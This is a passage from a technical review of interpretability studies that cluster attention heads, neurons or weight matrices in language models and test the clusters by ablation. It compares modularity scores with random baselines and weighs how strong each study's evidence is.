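Louvain divided these 133 heads into five clusters of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Louvain's result depends on the order in which it visits nodes, so Wang ran it ten times. Nine runs found five clusters and one found six, and Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.84 between the first run and the others, with a minimum of 0.67.

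Each cluster spans at least eight of the 12 layers rather than forming a block of neighbouring layers. Heads in distant layers are about twice as likely to share an edge as heads in adjacent layers. Depth, which can inflate the Q of a plain layered network, is therefore unlikely to explain these clusters.

One cluster also matches a known function. Induction heads let a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Wang identified five of them from their behaviour, and all five were in the same cluster in every run. Five heads picked at random from the 133 would all land in the same cluster in the first run about once in 440 tries, so the match is probably not luck. A possible reason for it is that one head in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, has the strongest coupling of its kind to each of the five.

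### What a random graph would score

Wang's account of the clustering gives no random-graph score to set beside the 0.283. Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a rough one. With 717 edges among 133 nodes, a proportion $p=0.082$ of all possible edges exist, so a random graph should reach

$$Q\approx0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-0.082}{0.082\times133}}\approx0.28$$

Nearly half of the edges have a strength of 2 or 3, and allowing for this unevenness in the same derivation raises the figure to about 0.30. The formula is only approximate for such a small graph, and it doesn't account for some heads having far more edges than others. Still, the result is no reason to think that the head graph is more modular than would be expected by chance.

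The clusters may still be meaningful, since Reichardt and Bornholdt's test graphs showed that a graph can contain real groups even when its best Q is unremarkable. But the clusters' credibility has to come from evidence other than the score.

Comparing the head graph with randomised copies would be a better test than using a formula. A researcher could make each copy by repeatedly picking two edges that run between the same two layers and swapping their endpoints in the later layer. This preserves every head's number of edges and the number of edges between each pair of layers. Running Louvain ten times on each copy would give a baseline for the agreement between runs as well as for Q. A few heads with many edges might produce an average agreement as high as 0.84 even without real groups. The copies would also show how often Louvain puts five heads with a strong common source in the same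 cluster.

### Removing the cluster that copies

Wang ablated the 30-head cluster containing the induction heads by fixing each head's output at its average value, then measured how well the model could still copy. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block. An intact model can't predict the first block but predicts the second almost perfectly, so the drop in error from the first block to the second measures copying.

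Freezing the cluster removed 94.7% of the model's copying ability. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, and at most 4.9%. Wang repeated the experiment on five other models, each time freezing the cluster with most of the model's top five induction heads. The controls here are new random draws, so the GPT-2 Small figure differs slightly.

| Model | Heads in cluster | Five induction heads ablated | Whole cluster ablated | Random, same layers | Random, outside cluster |
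|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(A figure above 100% means that the model did worse on the repeated block than on the first one.)

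The two smaller GPT-2 models give the clearest results. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the five best induction heads hardly affects copying, so anyone who chose those heads by their behaviour and tested only them would have concluded that they did not matter much. The GPT-Neo result is inconclusive, because ablating random sets does nearly as much damage as ablating the cluster, and Wang treats it as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the cluster contains 43% of all heads, so it is not a small part of the model, and half of the heads in the layer-matched control sets come from the cluster.

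In GPT-2 Small, the cluster's heads appear to compensate for one another. Ablating only the previous-token head in layer 4 removes 1.9% of copying. Ablating the other 24 heads that are not induction heads removes 13.5%, less than the 36.1% removed by ablating one of that group's random control sets. Ablating all 25 together removes 72.9%, and testing the heads separately would have missed most of this effect.

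These experiments show that the copying cluster matters for copying, but not that different clusters have different functions. Wang ablated only the cluster whose function was already known, so the functions, if any, of the other four clusters in GPT-2 Small remain unknown. Ablating the copying cluster also raised the error on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the damage was not confined to copying. A double dissociation would require a second function that depends on a different cluster.

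It is also unclear how much the clustering itself contributed. Removing the five induction heads and the 25 heads most strongly coupled to them might do just as much damage. If so, the couplings would be informative, but the partition would add little.

### Heads that are active together

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, also clusters heads and then ablates them, but bases the edges on activity instead of weights. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any single token and noted whether this was above or below the head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how well each head's state predicted every other head's state once the rest were known, and took the sizes of these estimates as the edge strengths.

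Xu used spectral clustering to produce the partitions, choosing the number of clusters that best matched an existing classification of the heads. Xu then tested one cluster from each partition, favouring clusters that were large, isolated and made up of one known type of head. The tests therefore cover the most promising cluster in each partition and give little evidence about a typical one.

Isolation here is the average edge strength inside the cluster divided by the average strength of its edges to other heads. The last two columns of the table give the change in the model's error (in nats) when Xu ablated the cluster and when Xu ablated five random sets of the same size.

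| Model and text | Heads | Isolation | Cluster ablated | Random sets ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | 5.8 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | 1.45 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | 3.01 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | 2.47 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 | 2.74 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Xu counts the first four as passes. The result for OLMo on natural text is the most convincing, because accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. For Pythia on natural text, the error barely changed, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% and the score the model gave the correct token dropped sharply. The results on artificial text are weaker than they look. That text tested copying, and the intact OLMo model got only 1% of the answers right, so there was almost no copying ability to remove.

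The last row is the most useful for judging clusters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. On natural text, clustering its heads recovered none of the known types. Xu then sorted the texts into four groups by their route through the model and clustered the heads separately for each group. In one group of 637 texts, the clusters matched the known types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.191, which is 3.05 standard deviations above the average for random groupings of the texts. But ablating the best cluster from this group improved the model's predictions, and improved them even more on texts outside the group.

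A cluster can therefore come from a statistically significant pattern without being something the model needs. The negative result is a little less clear than Xu suggests, though. Within the group of 637 texts, the score for the correct token fell by 1.52, which counts as harm by the study's own criteria. Random ablations also reduced the error on natural text in all three models, so the error is an unreliable measure of damage here.

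### Neurons that affect the same predictions

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested thousands of clusters instead of one per model. They worked with the individual neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and built the graph as follows:

1. Run the model on ten million short texts. For each one, estimate how much every neuron influences the model's top prediction by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of the prediction's log-probability with respect to it. Keep the five most influential neurons in each layer.
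2. For each pair of neurons, count the texts on which both made the list, and compare the count with what their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Draw an edge if the pair appeared together at least five times and the count was at least eight standard deviations above the prediction. The number of standard deviations is the edge's strength.

Suppose two neurons each make the list on 1% of the texts. By chance they would appear together about 1,000 times, give or take 32, so they need roughly 1,250 joint appearances to get an edge. The usual formula for Q makes a similar correction for nodes with many edges when it scores the partition, whereas here the correction is made earlier, when the edges are assigned.

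To find clusters, Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm with a score called the Constant Potts Model in place of Q:

$$\sum_c\left(s_c-\gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right)$$

where $s_c$ is the total edge strength inside cluster $c$, $n_c$ is its number of neurons, and $\gamma$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Merging two clusters raises this score only if the average strength between their members, counting missing edges as zero, is above $\gamma$. The rest of the graph makes no difference, so this score avoids the resolution limit.

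The search was run at six values of $\gamma$, and the resulting clusters of up to 128 neurons were pooled. Each cluster then had to pass three tests on new texts. The tests use the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after an ablation, which is 0 if the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more.

- **Necessity:** setting the cluster's neurons to zero changes the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
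- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other neurons in the same layers to zero, except a few that are nearly always influential, leaves the prediction largely intact, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting the cluster's neurons to zero as well changes the prediction by at least 0.7. Without this condition, a cluster could pass the sufficiency test in layers that did not matter.

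One cluster makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Six of its neurons, in six different layers, produce most of this effect. On 8,000 random texts ending in "an", ablating these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six neurons and four of the always-influential ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The cluster also seems specific to "an", since 99.7% of the 20,339 texts on which the full cluster passed all three tests ended in that word.

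These six neurons also compensate for one another. When the researchers removed any one of them on texts where the cluster had passed, the divergence stayed below 0.07. The strongest neuron and just one other were nearly sufficient, but the other five were also sufficient without the strongest. Other clusters depend more on single neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

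### How often the neuron clusters work

At least one cluster passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new texts. The figure drops to 8.7% if a single cluster has to pass across four or more layers at once, and to 3.3% for 12 or more layers. Shilov and colleagues note that 10.3% is not an upper limit, since their method could have missed clusters that exist.

Some of the successes are due to chance, because a text counts as a success if any of thousands of clusters passes in any of the sets of layers tried. To measure how often arbitrary groups would succeed, the researchers did a separate run with one million texts in which they shuffled neurons between clusters while keeping each cluster's size and layers. The shuffled clusters covered 2.91% of texts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. This baseline is much more informative than a random graph's Q because it measures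 success at the functional test itself.

In the same run, coverage depended heavily on how the edges were defined. When the researchers chose each text's neurons by activation alone, ignoring their effect on the prediction, coverage fell to between 2.5% and 2.7%. This is slightly worse than the shuffled clusters, but the comparison is a little unfair because the shuffled clusters reuse neurons already shown to be influential. Choosing neurons by slope alone gave 6.3%. Neurons that are active together may simply respond to the same text, and these results suggest that grouping them is a poor way to find parts that control what the model does next.

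Clusters from the best single resolution $\gamma$ covered 5.7% of texts. Clusters from the best pair of resolutions covered 8.1%, but that pair did not include the best single resolution. Pooling clusters from several resolutions therefore makes more sense than choosing the partition with the highest score.

Most of the clusters have narrow functions. According to labels from a language model, 42% of the clusters complete common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% suppress or promote particular tokens. Only 3.7% carry out retrieval or computation, though these include clusters for addition and multiplication.

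"Sufficient" also has a limited meaning here, because the rest of the model, including all the attention heads and every layer outside the tested set, keeps running normally. The interventions affect only the last token of each text, so the processing of earlier tokens remains intact. This is much weaker than showing that a cluster can do its job alone, as Csordás and colleagues did for addition in a small network.

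### Starting from skills and topics

Other studies use information about tasks to form the clusters. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied Llama 2 and two related chat models in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. Their nodes were whole weight matrices, such as the matrix that computes one layer's attention queries.

They connected the matrices to skills through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT labelled the questions with the cognitive skills they required, from a list of 53 that included planning and working memory. The researchers then pruned the model separately for each set and recorded what share of each matrix survived. Combining the two gave every matrix a profile of skills. The strength of the edge between matrices $a$ and $b$ is

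$$P_{ab}=\sum_s B_{sa}B_{sb}$$

where $B_{sa}$ is the importance of matrix $a$ for skill $s$. They ran Louvain 100 times and combined the results into one partition.

The clusters had significantly different mixtures of skills. But the graph joins matrices with similar skill profiles, so its clusters would tend to differ in this way for any model. In a second graph, with skills as the nodes, the clusters barely matched psychologists' categories such as memory or language (adjusted Rand indices between about −0.05 and 0.08).

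For their intervention, Bhandari and colleagues matched each set of questions to the cluster with the most similar skill profile, then trained only the matrices in that cluster. This changed the weights more than training randomly chosen matrices did, but the resulting models were no more accurate. Training all the matrices worked best. These results held for all three models and both pruning methods.

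This is evidence against a strict division of skills between clusters of matrices, but it is not decisive. Each random set contained the same types of matrix as the cluster, taken from only one or two layers away, so if skills depend on a broad range of layers, the random sets would have been nearly as suitable as the cluster. Training also tests whether a part is a good place to learn a skill, not whether the model already relies on that part. Ablating each cluster and measuring the loss on matched and unmatched questions would have been a more direct test.

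Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, do without predefined skills. They divide the neurons of a Qwen2.5 model and a collection of texts into groups at the same time, and pair each group of neurons with a group of texts. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one pair. The method has no graph of neurons. It maximises the product of two quantities:

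$$\mathcal L=\xi\cdot B,\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own pair, $K$ is the number of pairs, and $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in pair $k$. The balance term $B$ prevents tiny groups. If we split 100 neurons and 100 texts into two equal pairs, $B$ is 2,500, but if one of the two pairs has only one neuron and one text, $B$ is about 2.

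The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the group that raises the score most, then does the same for the texts, and repeats until nothing changes. With ten groups in the three-billion-parameter model, it reached a score of 20.8, compared with 12.9 for k-means, the best of the other methods. This gap is expected because the other methods do not optimise this score. Running the same search on a shuffled table of activations would be a more informative baseline, because any search over enough partitions will find some neurons that happen to be active on some texts.

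Yu and colleagues also report that their groups capture more meaning and perform better in downstream tasks. However, neither high activation nor a shared topic shows what the model would lose without a group. Shilov and colleagues got weak results from activation alone, which is a reason for caution, although they selected a few neurons per text and did not test Yu and colleagues' method.

### Whether a better score predicts a larger effect

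| Study | Nodes | Edges or equivalent | Search | Main evidence about function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Attention heads | Match between writing and reading weights | Louvain, Q = 0.283 | Ablating one cluster stops copying |
| Xu | Attention heads | Activity together | Spectral clustering | Ablation harms four models or texts out of five |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons | Influence on the same predictions | Leiden, without Q | Clusters pass tests on 10.3% of texts, shuffled ones on about 3% |
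| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Similar skill profiles | Louvain, 100 runs | Training the matching cluster is no better than training random matrices |
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons and texts | Activation of neurons on texts | Own score and algorithm | Meaning of groups and downstream tasks |

None of these studies shows that a higher Q predicts a stronger effect of intervention. Wang gives Q for GPT-2 Small but ablates the cluster from only one of the ten runs. Ablating the matching cluster from every run would take little compute, but the scores fall in too narrow a range for this to reveal much about Q.

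Xu's five tests come closest, because each measures both separation and damage. After subtracting the average effect of the random sets, the damage is 1.25, 1.22, 1.56, 0.29 and −0.57 nats, in the order of the table. The rank correlation between damage and isolation is 0.5, but five unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation at least that high more than a fifth of the time. The tests also differ in model, text and cluster size. Isolation is a different measure from Q, although both compare connections within clusters with connections between them.

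Shilov and colleagues could use the neuron clusters for a much better test of whether clusters with stronger internal edges have larger or more specific effects. At one resolution alone, 5,281 clusters explained at least ten new texts each. The test would have to include the clusters that failed, since leaving them out could hide the relationship. Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about ordinary weight graphs, because the edges in this graph already come from estimates of each neuron's effect on the prediction.
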